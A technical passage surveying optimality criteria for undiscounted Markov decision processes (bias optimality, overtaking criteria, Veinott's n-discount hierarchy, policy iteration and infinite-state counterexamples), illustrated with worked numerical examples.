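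The bias equation also doesn't determine the level of h, since adding the same constant in both states leaves it true. The third equation resolves both problems. For a policy that attains all three maxima, the equation is h + w = Pw. Multiplying by P∗ gives P∗h + P∗w = P∗w, so P∗h = 0. The bias satisfies this condition, and adding a nonzero constant to h would violate it. For the machine, the solution has h equal to 1.67 when the machine works and −8.33 when it is broken, and w is 16.67 higher in the broken state. Waiting leaves an even chance that the machine stays broken, so it has a higher expected w than paying, and the third equation breaks the tie in favor of waiting. In any finite MDP, a stationary policy that attains all three maxima is bias-optimal.

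Lewis and Puterman observe that the bias is easy to understand when policies differ only in states that the process soon leaves for good, because it is then just the extra reward collected on the way. They find it much harder to understand when the process keeps returning to every state, and they say that the bias then contains an implicit form of discounting. The machine example fits this description, since the three equations do not contain β but their solution still gives the policy that postpones the expense.

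### Three decision problems in place of one

Veinott addressed how to compute a bias-optimal policy in a 1966 paper. Denardo's *Computing a Bias-Optimal Policy in a Discrete-Time Markov Decision Problem* (1970) split the task into a sequence of three simple MDPs, each of which linear programming or policy iteration can solve.

1. Maximise the gain. The answer is 5.
2. Subtract 5 from every reward and find the highest expected total up to the next time the machine is broken. A working machine earns 1 a day above the gain for ten days on average, so its relative value is 10. From a broken machine, both actions give 0, so both survive.
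3. Keep the surviving actions and the transition probabilities, but replace the reward in each state by minus its relative value, which is −10 for a working machine and 0 for a broken one. Maximise the gain of this new problem.

In the last problem, waiting has a gain of −10 × 5/6 = −8.33 and paying has a gain of −10 × 10/11 = −9.09, so the gain from waiting is higher by 0.76. Adding −8.33 to the relative values of 10 and 0 gives the bias, 1.67 and −8.33.

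An owner is rewarded for having a broken machine at the end because the total reward over T steps is T times the gain, plus the relative value of the starting state, minus the expected relative value of the final state. The less value the machine has left at the end, the more the owner has already collected. Multichain problems need more care because the bias equation has a separate free constant for each set of states that a policy keeps returning to.

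Policy iteration can also work on the bias directly. Cao and Zhang, in *Bias Optimality for Multichain Markov Decision Processes*, derive a formula that compares the biases of two policies with equal gains, and their algorithm follows from it. One way to write the comparison is

new bias − old bias = (sum over time of the one-step advantages of switching) − P∗h,

where h is the old bias and P∗ belongs to the new policy. For an owner who switches from paying to waiting, every one-step advantage is zero because the actions tie. But the old bias, 0.91 for a working machine and −9.09 for a broken one, averages −0.76 under waiting. The bias therefore rises by 0.76. An algorithm that looked only at one-step advantages would stop at either policy.

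### Stationary policies are enough

Veinott conjectured that an average overtaking optimal stationary policy always exists. Denardo and Miller (1968) proved this for finite MDPs in *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting* and gave a necessary and sufficient condition for a policy to be optimal.

In the unichain case, the three equations show why a policy that changes over time cannot do better than a bias-optimal one. Suppose first that such a policy uses only actions that attain the maximum in the bias equation. Its expected total reward over T steps is then Tg + h(s₀) − E[h(s_T)], where s₀ is the starting state and s_T the state at the horizon. To beat a bias-optimal policy on average, it would have to keep the expected value of h below zero on average. But by the third equation, the expected value of w rises by at most the expected value of h at each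 step, so it would fall without limit. This is impossible because w takes only finitely many values.

A rival policy might also use actions that do not satisfy the bias equation, each of which loses at least some fixed positive amount. If the expected number of these actions is finite, they have no lasting effect on the average of h. If it is infinite, the losses grow without limit. So a stationary bias-optimal policy is average overtaking optimal against every rival, including history-dependent ones.

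### How close this comes to overtaking

If no stationary policy has a periodic chain, the lead of one stationary policy over another with the same gain converges to the difference in their biases without averaging. A bias-optimal policy is therefore overtaking optimal among stationary policies. Waiting for the machine to recover satisfies a stronger condition, since it is never behind any policy, stationary or not, at any horizon. This is because the total depends only on the probability that the machine is working at the horizon, and no policy makes that probability lower than waiting does.

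The agreement can fail when policies are allowed to change over time. Nowak and Vega-Amaya (1999) recount in *A counterexample on overtaking optimality* that Brown had constructed an aperiodic MDP in which one stationary policy overtakes every other stationary policy, but no policy, stationary or not, is overtaking optimal.

A simple loan shows how this can happen. On any day without a loan outstanding, an agent can borrow 1. The agent repays 2 the next day, then receives refunds of 0.5 a day, each with an even chance of being the last. The expected refunds total 1, so the loan's expected net value is zero. Never borrowing gives a total of 0 at every horizon, while borrowing at every opportunity gives an expected total that converges to −0.25, so never borrowing is the better stationary policy.

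An agent who borrows on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on has an expected total of almost exactly 1 on each of those days and about −1 the day after, and the total then climbs back towards 0. Never borrowing is not overtaking optimal, because it is behind this policy by about 1 at infinitely many horizons. Occasional borrowing is not overtaking optimal either, because it is behind never borrowing by about 1 on the day after each loan. Any policy whose total does not keep dipping in this way must borrow with a probability that tends to zero, and it is then behind the occasional borrower by about 1 at infinitely many horizons. So no policy is overtaking optimal. Under Veinott's criterion, however, both never borrowing and occasional borrowing are optimal, because the days of large gains and losses become so rare that they do not affect the average.

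This tolerance makes average overtaking ignore some advantages. If the loan cost 1 the next day and nothing followed, the occasional borrower would be ahead by 1 on rare days and never behind. Occasional borrowing would then be strictly better than never borrowing under the overtaking criterion, but equal to it under average overtaking. Jonsson notes that for this reason average overtaking is not, strictly speaking, an extension of the overtaking criterion.

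Nowak and Vega-Amaya added a counterexample that concerns only stationary policies. Their MDP is aperiodic and geometrically ergodic, which means that the state probabilities approach their long-run values at a geometric rate. Even so, no stationary policy is strong overtaking optimal, even when compared only with other stationary policies. Strong overtaking optimality is von Weizsäcker's stricter condition, which does not allow a vanishing shortfall. Jonsson cites the example as an ergodic MDP with no overtaking-optimal policy among the stationary ones. In a finite MDP without periodic chains, that can be true only of the strong version, because a bias-optimal policy always meets the weaker one against stationary rivals.

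The strong version can fail when two policies tie on bias. Consider a chain with two states that pay 3 and −3 and that switches state with probability 3/4 at each step. From a separate starting state, one action pays 0 and leads to the good state, and another pays 4 and leads to the bad one. The expected streams are

0, 3, −1.5, 0.75, … and 4, −3, 1.5, −0.75, ….

Both cumulative totals converge to 2. The first stream's lead over the second runs −4, 2, −1, 0.5, …, halving in size and changing sign at each step. Both actions are bias-optimal, but neither is strong overtaking optimal. Discounting breaks the tie in favour of the second stream at every β below one.

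A policy may still be overtaking optimal in a particular problem. For finite state spaces, Leizarowitz's *Overtaking and Almost-Sure Optimality for Infinite Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (1996) derives separate sufficient and necessary conditions for this.

### Sporadic overtaking

Another option is to keep comparing totals but weaken the requirement for optimality. Flesch, Predtetchinski and Solan (2017), in *Sporadic Overtaking Optimality in Markov Decision Problems*, study a criterion that L. E. Stern proposed in 1984. A policy is sporadic overtaking optimal if, compared with any other policy, its total is at least as high at infinitely many horizons. In Jonsson's example, both actions meet this criterion whenever c is between 0 and 2.

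Flesch and colleagues prove that a stationary sporadic overtaking-optimal policy exists in every finite MDP with deterministic transitions, provided that no policy randomises. A stationary policy then follows a path into a loop and repeats the loop for ever. One can construct a sporadic overtaking-optimal policy by choosing a loop with the highest average reward and then, among the paths that reach such a loop, one with the highest total reward. They also show that in deterministic models every Blackwell-optimal policy is sporadic overtaking optimal.

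A policy can be sporadic overtaking optimal without being bias optimal. Suppose an agent can earn 0 at every step or alternate between 1 and −1. The alternating policy has totals 1, 0, 1, 0, …. Earning 0 throughout matches these totals at every even horizon, so it is sporadic overtaking optimal. But its bias is 0, while the alternating policy has a bias of 1/2.

When transitions are random, an overtaking optimal policy may not exist. In one example from Flesch and colleagues, an agent can wait at no cost or take a reward of 1 once, at any time. After taking it, the agent enters a state that gives no reward. It leaves that state with probability 1/2 at each step and incurs a single cost of 1 when it does. At a distant horizon, the expected total is the probability that the agent has not yet incurred the cost. Taking the reward one step later doubles this probability, so delaying by one more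 step is always better at distant horizons. But never taking the reward gives a total of 0, which is worse than taking it at any date. For every policy, therefore, another policy has a higher expected total at all sufficiently distant horizons.

In this example, every policy's expected total tends to zero, so every policy is overtaking optimal under the definition that allows a vanishing shortfall. Sporadic overtaking is more lenient in that it requires success at only some horizons, but it is stricter about small differences. Blackwell optimality requires the opposite of endless postponement. With any β below one, the agent should take the reward immediately because the cost comes later.

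When policies can randomise, there may be no best policy even if transitions are deterministic. Suppose the reward of 1 is always followed by a reward of −1 on the next step and nothing afterwards. Without randomising, every policy has a total of 0 at distant horizons, so all of them are optimal. But an agent who waits with probability p at each step has an expected total of (1 − p)pᵀ⁻¹ at horizon T, which is the probability of having taken the reward on the last step. This is positive at every horizon, and a larger p eventually gives a larger total, so again there is no best policy. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019) applies a definition of this type to problems where the agent wants to reach or avoid certain states, and finds that an optimal policy may not exist there either.

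Flesch and colleagues also tried comparing the rewards that policies actually realise instead of their expected values. Under one such definition, a policy beats another if, with probability one, its realised total eventually moves ahead and stays there. Suppose an agent can either do nothing or bet 1 on a fair coin at each step. A policy of betting until the winnings reach 10 and then stopping succeeds with probability one, because a symmetric random walk eventually reaches every whole number. A target of 11 is also reached with probability one, so it beats a target of 10, and every target is likewise beaten by the next higher one, even though all these policies have an expected total of zero at every horizon.

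## Veinott's n-discount hierarchy, 1969 to 1975

Bias optimality allows a policy to delay a reward by any fixed number of steps, which Blackwell optimality rules out. In 1969 Veinott defined a sequence of criteria, each at least as strict as the one before, that runs from average reward through bias optimality to Blackwell optimality. The sequence depends on a complete expansion of the discounted value near β = 1, which Veinott and Bruce Miller published the same year. Blackwell had found only the first two terms of this expansion.

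### The full expansion

In terms of the interest rate ρ = (1 − β)/β, the value of a stationary policy is

v = (I − βP)⁻¹ r = (1 + ρ)(ρI + I − P)⁻¹ r.

Setting ρ to zero does not work, because I − P turns every constant vector into zero and so has no inverse. Miller and Veinott isolated the part that grows without limit:

v = (1 + ρ)[y₋₁/ρ + y₀ + ρy₁ + ρ²y₂ + …],

where y₋₁ = P∗r and yₙ = (−1)ⁿHⁿ⁺¹r for n = 0, 1, 2, …. A series like this, which starts at a negative power, is a Laurent expansion. H is the matrix (I − P + P∗)⁻¹ − P∗ from Blackwell's second term, and its usual name is the deviation matrix. The first coefficient, y₋₁, is the gain and the next, y₀ = Hr, is the bias.

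The proof takes three facts about H and P∗: (I − P)P∗ = 0, (I − P)H = I − P∗ and P∗H = 0. Multiply ρI + I − P by the series

P∗/ρ + H − ρH² + ρ²H³ − ….

Multiplying the series by ρI + I − P turns P∗/ρ into P∗, H into ρH + I − P∗, and −ρH² into −ρ²H² − ρH. Successive terms cancel and leave only I, so the series is the inverse of ρI + I − P.

The entry of H in row s and column s′ is the expected number of extra visits to s′ when the process starts in s, compared with visiting s′ at the long-run rate from the beginning. If the owner waits for a broken machine to recover, starting with a working machine gives 0.28 more expected working days than the long-run rate of five in six would, and starting with a broken one gives 1.39 fewer. The difference is 1.67 working days, so at 6 a day a working machine is worth 10 more than a broken one.

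For a smaller example, take a state that pays 1 at every step and that the process leaves with probability 1/2 at each step, for a state that pays nothing for ever. The value satisfies v = 1 + βv/2, so v = 2/(2 − β). Putting β = 1/(1 + ρ) gives

v = 2(1 + ρ)/(1 + 2ρ) = (1 + ρ)(2 − 4ρ + 8ρ² − …),

so y₋₁ = 0, y₀ = 2, y₁ = −4 and y₂ = 8. The deviation matrix gives the same numbers. Its rows are (2, −2) and (0, 0), since the process spends two steps on average in the paying state and none in the long run. Squaring it doubles the top row, and so does each further multiplication.

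At β = 0.9 the value is 1.818, and stopping the series after one, two, three and four terms gives 2.222, 1.728, 1.838 and 1.814. At β = 0.5, where ρ = 1, the series 2 − 4 + 8 − … diverges, although the value is finite (4/3). The series converges when ρ is less than the smallest distance |1 − λ| between 1 and any other eigenvalue λ of P. Here λ = 1/2, so ρ must be below 1/2 and β above 2/3. If the starting state affects a process for a long time, P has another eigenvalue close to 1, so the series converges only for β very near 1.

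Cao and Zhang (2005), in *The nth-Order Bias Optimality for Multi-chain Markov Decision Processes*, write the coefficients directly in terms of the reward stream u₀, u₁, u₂, …. With averaging where the sums oscillate,

y₀ = (u₀ − g) + (u₁ − g) + (u₂ − g) + …
y₁ = −[1(u₀ − g) + 2(u₁ − g) + 3(u₂ − g) + …]
y₂ = 1(u₀ − g) + 3(u₁ − g) + 6(u₂ − g) + ….

The bias weights a reward equally whenever it arrives. y₁ penalizes a reward in proportion to how late it arrives, so of two policies with equal gain and bias, the one with the higher y₁ gets its rewards earlier. Cao and Zhang also point out that the coefficients can be interpreted without discounting, because each yₙ from y₁ onwards is the bias the policy would have if the reward in every state were −yₙ₋₁. Denardo used the same substitution in the last of the three problems for computing a bias-optimal policy.

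### The criteria

For n = −1, 0, 1, 2, …, Veinott called a policy n-discount optimal if its value v∗ satisfies

lim inf (v∗ − v)/(1 − β)ⁿ ≥ 0 as β approaches one,

for the value v of every rival policy and from every starting state. With n = −1 the difference is multiplied by 1 − β, which leaves only the gains. With n = 0 the condition is Blackwell's near optimality, so any shortfall has to vanish in the limit. With n = 1 a shortfall has to vanish faster than 1 − β does, with n = 2 faster than (1 − β)², and so on.

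A policy that meets one of these conditions also meets all those with smaller n, because multiplying by a positive power of 1 − β can't make a nonnegative lower limit negative. The converse is false. Receiving a reward of 1 one step late reduces the discounted value by 1 − β, which tends to 0 as β approaches 1, so 0-discount optimality allows the delay. Dividing that loss by 1 − β gives 1 for every β, so the delay is not 1-discount optimal.

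Dewanto and Gallagher describe the n-discount criteria as Veinott's way of obtaining Blackwell-optimal policies. A Blackwell-optimal policy has a discounted value at least as high as that of any other policy for all β close enough to one, so it is n-discount optimal for every n.

### Comparing coefficients in order

One can compare two stationary policies from a given starting state by their coefficients in dictionary order: gains first, then biases if the gains are equal, then y₁ if the biases are also equal, and so on. Veinott's central theorem is that a stationary policy is n-discount optimal exactly when, from every starting state, its list y₋₁, y₀, …, yₙ is at least as high in this order as any other stationary policy's list.

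*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* has a short proof. Let dₖ be the difference between the two policies' coefficients of order k, so that the difference in value is

(1 + ρ)(d₋₁/ρ + d₀ + ρd₁ + …).

Dividing by ρⁿ gives the same limit as dividing by (1 − β)ⁿ, because (1 − β)/ρ = β tends to one. If d₋₁, …, dₙ are all zero, the quotient is of order ρ and tends to zero. Otherwise, let dₖ be the first nonzero coefficient. The leading term of the quotient is then dₖρᵏ⁻ⁿ, so the limit is dₖ if k = n and infinite with the sign of dₖ if k < n.

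This argument compares only stationary policies, but comparison with a Blackwell-optimal policy extends it to all policies. When β is near one, no policy has a higher value than a Blackwell-optimal one. If a stationary policy matches the Blackwell-optimal policy's coefficients up to order n, its value is lower by at most a constant multiple of ρⁿ⁺¹, so no other policy's value exceeds its value by more than that.

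For n = −1 the theorem gives gain optimality, and for n = 0 it gives bias optimality, which means maximal bias among the policies of maximal gain. If a stationary policy is n-discount optimal for every n, all its coefficients equal those of a Blackwell-optimal policy. The two policies then have the same value for all small ρ, so the first is also Blackwell optimal.

### What the higher orders detect

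Suppose an agent chooses once between the reward streams 1, 0, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, …. With discount factor β, their values are 1 and β, which differ by 1 − β. In a second problem, the agent chooses between 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, … and 0, 2, 0, 0, …. Their values are 1 + β² and 2β, which differ by (1 − β)².

| Stream | y₋₁ | y₀ | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, … | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0, … | 0 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
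| 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, … | 0 | 2 | −4 | 7 |
| 0, 2, 0, 0, … | 0 | 2 | −4 | 6 |

Taking the single reward immediately gives the higher y₁. Splitting the reward of 2 into an early half and a late half gives the same y₁ as taking it all in the middle, because the average arrival date is the same. These two streams first differ at y₂, which is higher for the split stream.

Each further step of delay reduces a reward's discounted value by a little less than the step before. Moving a reward of 1 from step 1 to step 0 adds 1 − β to the total discounted value, while moving another from step 1 to step 2 subtracts only β(1 − β). So order 1 favours early rewards, and order 2 favours rewards that are spread out around the same average date.

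The prompt reward leads the delayed one by 1 at the first horizon and by 0 at every later one, and the split reward's lead is 1, −1, 0, 0, …. Both leads are zero at distant horizons, so both pairs tie under the overtaking criterion, and averaging over horizons doesn't break either tie. Order 1 also breaks the tie in Jonsson's example with c = 1, because the discounted lead there is about half of 1 − β.

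The pattern continues indefinitely. The streams 1, 0, 3, 0, 0, … and 0, 3, 0, 1, 0, … differ in value by (1 − β)³ and tie until order 3. At β = 0.99, however, the three pairs differ by only 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.000001. A difference of order 3 matters in theory, since one policy is discount optimal at every β and the other at none, but it is hard to think of a practical problem in which finding it would be worth the effort.

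### Where the hierarchy stops

Although checking Blackwell optimality in principle takes infinitely many comparisons, a finite number of orders is enough for a finite MDP with N states, because the coefficients are vectors with N entries and each is the previous one multiplied by the same matrix.

Let b be a stationary Blackwell-optimal policy, and let m be the number of its recurrent classes, the separate sets of states that it keeps returning to. P∗ maps all its coefficients from y₀ onwards to zero. The vectors that P∗ maps to zero form a space of dimension N − m, since P∗ has rank m. So at most N − m of the coefficients y₁, y₂, y₃, … can come before one that is a linear combination of its predecessors. Every later coefficient is also a linear combination of its predecessors, because multiplying the relation by −H gives a relation for the next coefficient. Sladký uses this dependence to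 show that the comparisons can end.

Now suppose that another stationary policy matches b up to order N − m. For any stationary policy, substituting the expansion into v = r + βPv and comparing powers of ρ gives

Py₋₁ = y₋₁
r + Py₀ = y₋₁ + y₀
Pyₙ = yₙ₋₁ + yₙ for n = 1, 2, ….

The two policies have the same coefficients on the right-hand sides up to order N − m, so their transition matrices have the same effect on y₁, …, y_{N−m}. Every later coefficient of b is a combination of these, so the matrices have the same effect on it too. All of b's coefficients therefore satisfy the other policy's equations. Those equations have only one solution, because each determines what the previous one left free, so the two policies have identical coefficients at every order. Hence an (N − m)-discount optimal stationary policy is Blackwell optimal.

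Most of the differences between the published cut-offs have simple explanations. According to Dewanto and Gallagher, Veinott originally showed that N-discount optimality is enough for Blackwell optimality, and later work refined N to N − m, where m is the number of recurrent classes under the Blackwell-optimal policy. Cao and Zhang credit Veinott with making this refinement in 1974. They state it as N − m + 1 because they number the gain as order 0 and the bias as order 1, but the result is the same. Since every finite chain has at least one recurrent class, order N − 1 is always sufficient.

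*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* mentions in passing that order N − 2 suffices in general, which is slightly too low. A counterexample uses the state that pays 1 and that the process leaves with probability 1/2. It calls the existing action "slow" and adds a second action, "fast", which pays 2 and makes the process leave at once. With two states, N − 2 = 0, and both actions are 0-discount optimal because each has a gain of 0 and a bias of 2. But fast is worth 2, while slow is worth 2/(2 − β), which is less than 2 for every β below 1. The difference appears at order 1, where fast has −2 and slow has −4. The paper's proofs do not use the remark.

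The cut-off N − m is always enough, but many problems need fewer orders. For example, a model of the choice between the reward streams 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, … and 0, 2, 0, 0, … has five states, including a final state with zero reward. The cut-off is therefore order 4, but order 2 is enough to choose between them. In models without randomness and with rewards of fixed size, an order that grows roughly as the square root of N is enough.

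### Nested optimality equations

Suppose an agent in state s takes action a once and then returns to a stationary policy with coefficients y₋₁, y₀, y₁, …. The advantage over following the policy throughout is itself a series in ρ, with the coefficients

order −1: E[y₋₁(s′)] − y₋₁(s)
order 0: r(s, a) + E[y₀(s′)] − y₀(s) − y₋₁(s)
order n ≥ 1: E[yₙ(s′)] − yₙ(s) − yₙ₋₁(s),

where s′ is the next state. When ρ is small enough, the sign of the advantage is the sign of the first coefficient that is not zero. A policy is Blackwell optimal if no action in any state has a positive first nonzero coefficient.

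This condition leads to a sequence of optimality equations. The gain equation and the bias equation come first, at orders −1 and 0, and the rest have the form

yₙ₋₁(s) + yₙ(s) = max E[yₙ(s′)] for n = 1, 2, ….

As before, each maximum is over the actions that attain all the earlier maxima. The case n = 1 is the third equation for bias optimality. The w in that equation is y₁, but the equation does not fix its level. For the policy that waits when the machine is broken, y₁ is −2.78 in the working state and 13.89 in the broken one, a difference of 16.67. The equation for n = 2 fixes the level of y₁, just as the equation for n = 1 fixes the level of the bias.

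Because of this lag, the equations up to order n do not exactly describe the n-discount optimal policies. Cao and Zhang prove that a stationary policy is n-discount optimal if it attains the maxima up to order n + 1, and that every n-discount optimal stationary policy attains the maxima up to order n. Both converses are false. Passing up a first reward of 1,000 is gain optimal but does not attain the maximum at order 0. Paying the mechanic attains the maxima at orders −1 and 0 but is not bias optimal.

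Cao and Zhang conclude that in multichain models no set of these equations is both necessary and sufficient for optimality at a given order. This problem does not arise for Blackwell optimality, because a stationary policy is Blackwell optimal exactly when it attains the maximum at every order.

### Policy iteration through the orders

Howard's policy iteration searches for an action with a positive one-step advantage at a single discount factor β. Miller and Veinott's version does this for all β near one at once, using the coefficients of the advantage. As Sladký recounts, this gave a constructive proof of Blackwell's existence theorem and an algorithm for finding a Blackwell-optimal policy.

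The algorithm starts with any stationary policy and computes its coefficients. Once H is known, each additional order takes one multiplication by −H. The algorithm then checks every action in every state, and switches to an action if the first nonzero coefficient of its advantage is positive. It stops when no such action exists.

For example, we can add a third action, "idle", to the state with the actions "slow" and "fast". Idling gives zero reward and keeps the process in the same state.

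1. Start with idle, whose coefficients are all zero. Slow has an advantage of 1 at order 0 and fast has an advantage of 2. Both are improvements, and the algorithm can switch to either. Suppose it switches to slow.
2. Slow has the coefficients 0, 2, −4. The advantage of fast is zero at orders −1 and 0. At order 1 it is 0 + 4 − 2 = 2, because the next state has y₁ = 0. The algorithm switches to fast.
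3. Fast has the coefficients 0, 2, −2. Slow now has an advantage of −1 at order 1 and idle has −2, so the algorithm stops.

At the last step, idle has an advantage of zero at order 0, because idling once and then using fast only delays the reward, and a delay does not change the order-0 term. An agent who idled for ever, however, would lose the whole reward of 2. The number of recurrent classes also depends on the policy. Idling makes both states permanent, so there are two recurrent classes and N − m would be 0. Fast has only one, which gives the correct cut-off of 1.

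For every β close enough to one, each round of switches raises the value of at least one starting state and lowers the value of no other. The algorithm therefore never returns to an earlier policy, and it must stop because there are finitely many policies. An action that led to states with a higher gain would have a positive advantage at order −1, which would take priority over anything at later orders.

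Someone who wants only n-discount optimality can stop earlier, but must still check advantages up to order n + 1, because an advantage at that order can raise the coefficient of order n. When the machine's owner pays the mechanic, waiting once has zero advantage at orders −1 and 0 and an advantage of 4.55 at order 1. An owner who switches to waiting collects this advantage every day the machine is broken, which is one day in six, so the bias, which is the coefficient of order 0, rises by 4.55/6 = 0.76.

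In general, an advantage of order n in a state that the new policy keeps returning to accumulates into a difference of order n − 1. If the policy leaves the state for good, it collects the advantage only a limited number of times, so the advantage stays at order n. Fast and slow are an example of the second case, since the process leaves their state permanently.

One can also optimise one order at a time instead of comparing full lists. In Cao and Zhang's version, the first stage finds a gain-optimal policy. The second stage discards actions that would lower the expected gain and searches among the rest for a bias-optimal policy. The third discards actions that fail the bias equation and maximises y₁. Later stages continue in the same way up to the required order. At the stage for order n, an action qualifies if its advantage is positive at order n, or zero at order n and positive at order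 n + 1.

The algorithm in Puterman's textbook separates these two tests. It moves to order n + 1 only when no improvements remain at order n, and returns to order n after any change. Cao and Zhang allow a switch at order n in one state and at order n + 1 in another during the same round, and argue that this generally saves computation. Their convergence proof compares policies directly, without the Laurent expansion. They think n-discount optimality is unpopular because its theory is complicated, and hope that a simpler derivation will help.

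### The same hierarchy without discounting

Lippman had proved that 0-discount optimality is the same as average overtaking optimality. Sladký (1974) extended the equivalence to every order and to policies that change over time.

The averaging criteria start from D(T), one policy's lead over another in cumulative expected reward after T steps. Criterion l replaces D by its running total l times, divides by T, and requires the lower limit as T grows to be at least zero. With l = 0 this compares average rewards, and with l = 1 it is average overtaking. Sladký proved that criterion l is equivalent to (l − 1)-discount optimality in every finite MDP.

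When the prompt reward is compared with the delayed one, D is 1, 0, 0, …. Its running total is 1, 1, 1, …, which tends to 0 when divided by T, so the streams tie at l = 1. A second running total gives 1, 2, 3, …, and dividing by T gives 1, so the prompt reward is ahead at l = 2, which corresponds to n = 1. When the split reward is compared with the single reward of 2, D is 1, −1, 0, 0, …, its running total is 1, 0, 0, …, and the streams first differ at l = 3.

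The two hierarchies agree because taking a running total of a sequence divides its discounted sum by 1 − β, as does moving up one order in Veinott's definition. One hierarchy still uses an Abel limit and the other a Cesàro limit, and the hard part of the proof is relating these limits for policies that change over time. In *Sensitive optimality criteria in countable state dynamic programming*, Hordijk and Sladky (1975) attribute both families of criteria to Veinott, number them so that the indices match, and prove the equivalence for some models with countably many states.

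Sladký's proof also gives a condition that any policy can be tested against, even one that uses the whole history. Take the advantages of single actions relative to a Blackwell-optimal policy. A policy is n-discount optimal exactly when it satisfies two requirements:

- At every time, the expected advantage of its actions is zero at all orders up to n.
- The long-run average of the expected advantage at order n + 1 is zero.

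Since an action's first nonzero advantage over a Blackwell-optimal policy is never positive, the first requirement rules out any action that loses at order n or below, even if the agent uses it only once. The second requirement allows actions that lose at order n + 1 if the agent uses them rarely enough.

The earlier loan of 1, with 2 repaid the next day and expected refunds of 1 after that, fits this description. Compared with never borrowing, a single loan has an advantage of 0 at order 0 and −1 at order 1. Borrowing less and less often is 0-discount optimal because the average loss at order 1 vanishes, but it is not 1-discount optimal. An agent who borrows at every opportunity takes a loan every four days on average. The losses at order 1 then add up to −1/4 at order 0, the limit of the agent's expected total reward.

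For gain optimality (n = −1), the second requirement concerns order 0. An agent can pass up a reward of 1,000 on the first day, and again on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, without lowering its average reward. Once n reaches the number of states, a policy that meets the first requirement has zero advantage at every order, so the second requirement excludes no further policies.

### Beyond transition probabilities

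Miller and Veinott's results covered substochastic matrices, whose rows can sum to less than one because the process may stop. Rothblum (1975), in *Normalized Markov Decision Chains I; Sensitive Discount Optimality*, extended them to any matrix with non-negative entries whose spectral radius, the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue, is at most one. A row can then sum to more than one, as in a population where each adult has two young and then dies, and each young animal has an even chance of becoming an adult. The matrix has rows (0, 2) and (0.5, 0), and its spectral radius is 1 because the population neither grows nor shrinks over two steps.

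A spectral radius of at most one ensures that the discounted value is finite for every β below one, but it does not keep undiscounted rewards bounded. Suppose a parent survives for ever and adds one permanent offspring at each step. The matrix has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and its t-th power has top row (1, t). If each offspring earns 1 per step, the reward per step grows in proportion to time, and the expansion of the value starts at ρ⁻² instead of ρ⁻¹. Comparisons of policies in this wider class may therefore have to begin below order −1. Rothblum generalised Miller and Veinott's policy improvement algorithm to find a stationary policy that is optimal for all sufficiently small positive interest rates.

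The expansion also works in continuous time. In *Sensitive Discount Optimality in Controlled One-Dimensional Diffusions*, Puterman (1974) studied a randomly moving point on an interval, with finitely many actions and sufficiently smooth data. Second-order differential equations replace the linear equations for y₋₁, y₀, y₁ and the later coefficients. Puterman proved that for every finite n from 1 upwards, some n-discount optimal control is piecewise constant, meaning that it uses the same action throughout each of several subintervals. He also proved that a single control is optimal at every order, but guaranteed only that it is measurable, which is a much weaker property than being piecewise constant.

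## Infinite state spaces and arbitrary environments, from 1965

The finite theory works because a stationary policy's reward stream is a repeating sequence plus a remainder that, as Jonsson explains, shrinks exponentially. For the owner who waits for the machine to recover, the stream is a constant 5 plus a remainder of 1, 0.4, 0.16, 0.064, and so on. Such streams always have a long-run average, and the order of two streams' discounted values can change only finitely often as β approaches one.

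An agent that changes its policy over time can produce much more irregular reward streams. Bishop and colleagues use a process with a single state and two actions, which give rewards of 1 and 0. An agent that takes the first action with probability uₜ at step t can generate any sequence of expected rewards between 0 and 1. Such streams cause no problem in a finite MDP, because some stationary policy does at least as well. In this example, that policy always takes the first action.

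That guarantee no longer holds when there are infinitely many states. Suppose the states are 0, 1, 2, …, and state t gives reward uₜ and leads to state t + 1. This process has only one policy, which is stationary, and its rewards can form any bounded sequence.

### An optimal stopping point that keeps moving

Suppose an agent starts in state 1. In each state n it can stop and receive 1 − 1/n at every step for ever, or receive 0 and move on to state n + 1. Stopping in state n is worth (1 − 1/n)/(1 − β) at that moment, and moving on once before stopping is worth β(1 − 1/(n + 1))/(1 − β). Stopping at once is at least as good when

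β ≤ (n − 1)(n + 1)/n² = 1 − 1/n².

The same comparison one state earlier shows that moving from state n − 1 to state n is worthwhile when β is at least 1 − 1/(n − 1)². These bounds rise with n, so comparing neighbouring states is enough, and stopping in state n is optimal exactly when β lies between 1 − 1/(n − 1)² and 1 − 1/n². An agent with β = 0.9 stops in state 4, and one with β = 0.999 stops in state 32. No policy stays optimal as β approaches 1, so none is Blackwell optimal.

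For each fixed β, a stationary discount-optimal policy exists because rewards are bounded and each state has two actions. But as β approaches 1, these policies converge, state by state, to the policy of never stopping, which earns nothing. No policy maximizes average reward either. An agent that stops in every state from n onwards earns an average of at least 1 − 1/n, so the average can be made arbitrarily close to 1, but no policy earns exactly 1.

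Ashok Maitra published an example of this kind in 1965. *Denumerable State Markovian Decision Processes* (Derman, 1966) restates it in terms of costs. The agent incurs a cost of 1 per step while it moves along the states, and in state i it can settle forever at a cost of wᵢ per step, where the wᵢ decrease to zero. With wᵢ = 1/i and rewards equal to one minus costs, this is the stopping problem above, except that settling takes a step, which delays every option equally and so does not change the switching points. In a 1966 note, Maitra asked whether models with countably many states always have stationary policies that come within any chosen distance of the best. This example has such policies.

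*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes a similar trap. An agent can claim a single reward, which is worth (k − 1)/k if claimed at step k. An agent that lives for m steps does best to claim it at step m, so as m grows, the optimal policies converge to never claiming it.

Derman's second example has an optimal policy for average reward, but the policy has to be randomised. In one version, a hub gives a reward of 0 and leads to state i with probability 2⁻ⁱ, for i = 1, 2, 3, …. State i gives a reward of 1 − 1/(i + 1) at each step, and from there the agent can stay or go back to the hub. If the agent always stays in some of these states, it eventually reaches one of them and never leaves, so its expected average reward is below 1. An agent that always goes back spends half its time at the hub, where the reward is 0.

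Now let the agent leave state i with probability 2⁻ⁱ at each step. It stays there for 2ⁱ steps on average, so each state adds 2⁻ⁱ × 2ⁱ = 1 to the expected length of a round trip, making that length infinite. The share of time the agent spends in any finite group of states tends to zero, and its average reward tends to 1. An agent with memory could achieve this without randomising by staying in state i for exactly 2ⁱ steps. In a finite MDP, neither randomness nor memory can raise the best average reward.

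### A preference that never settles

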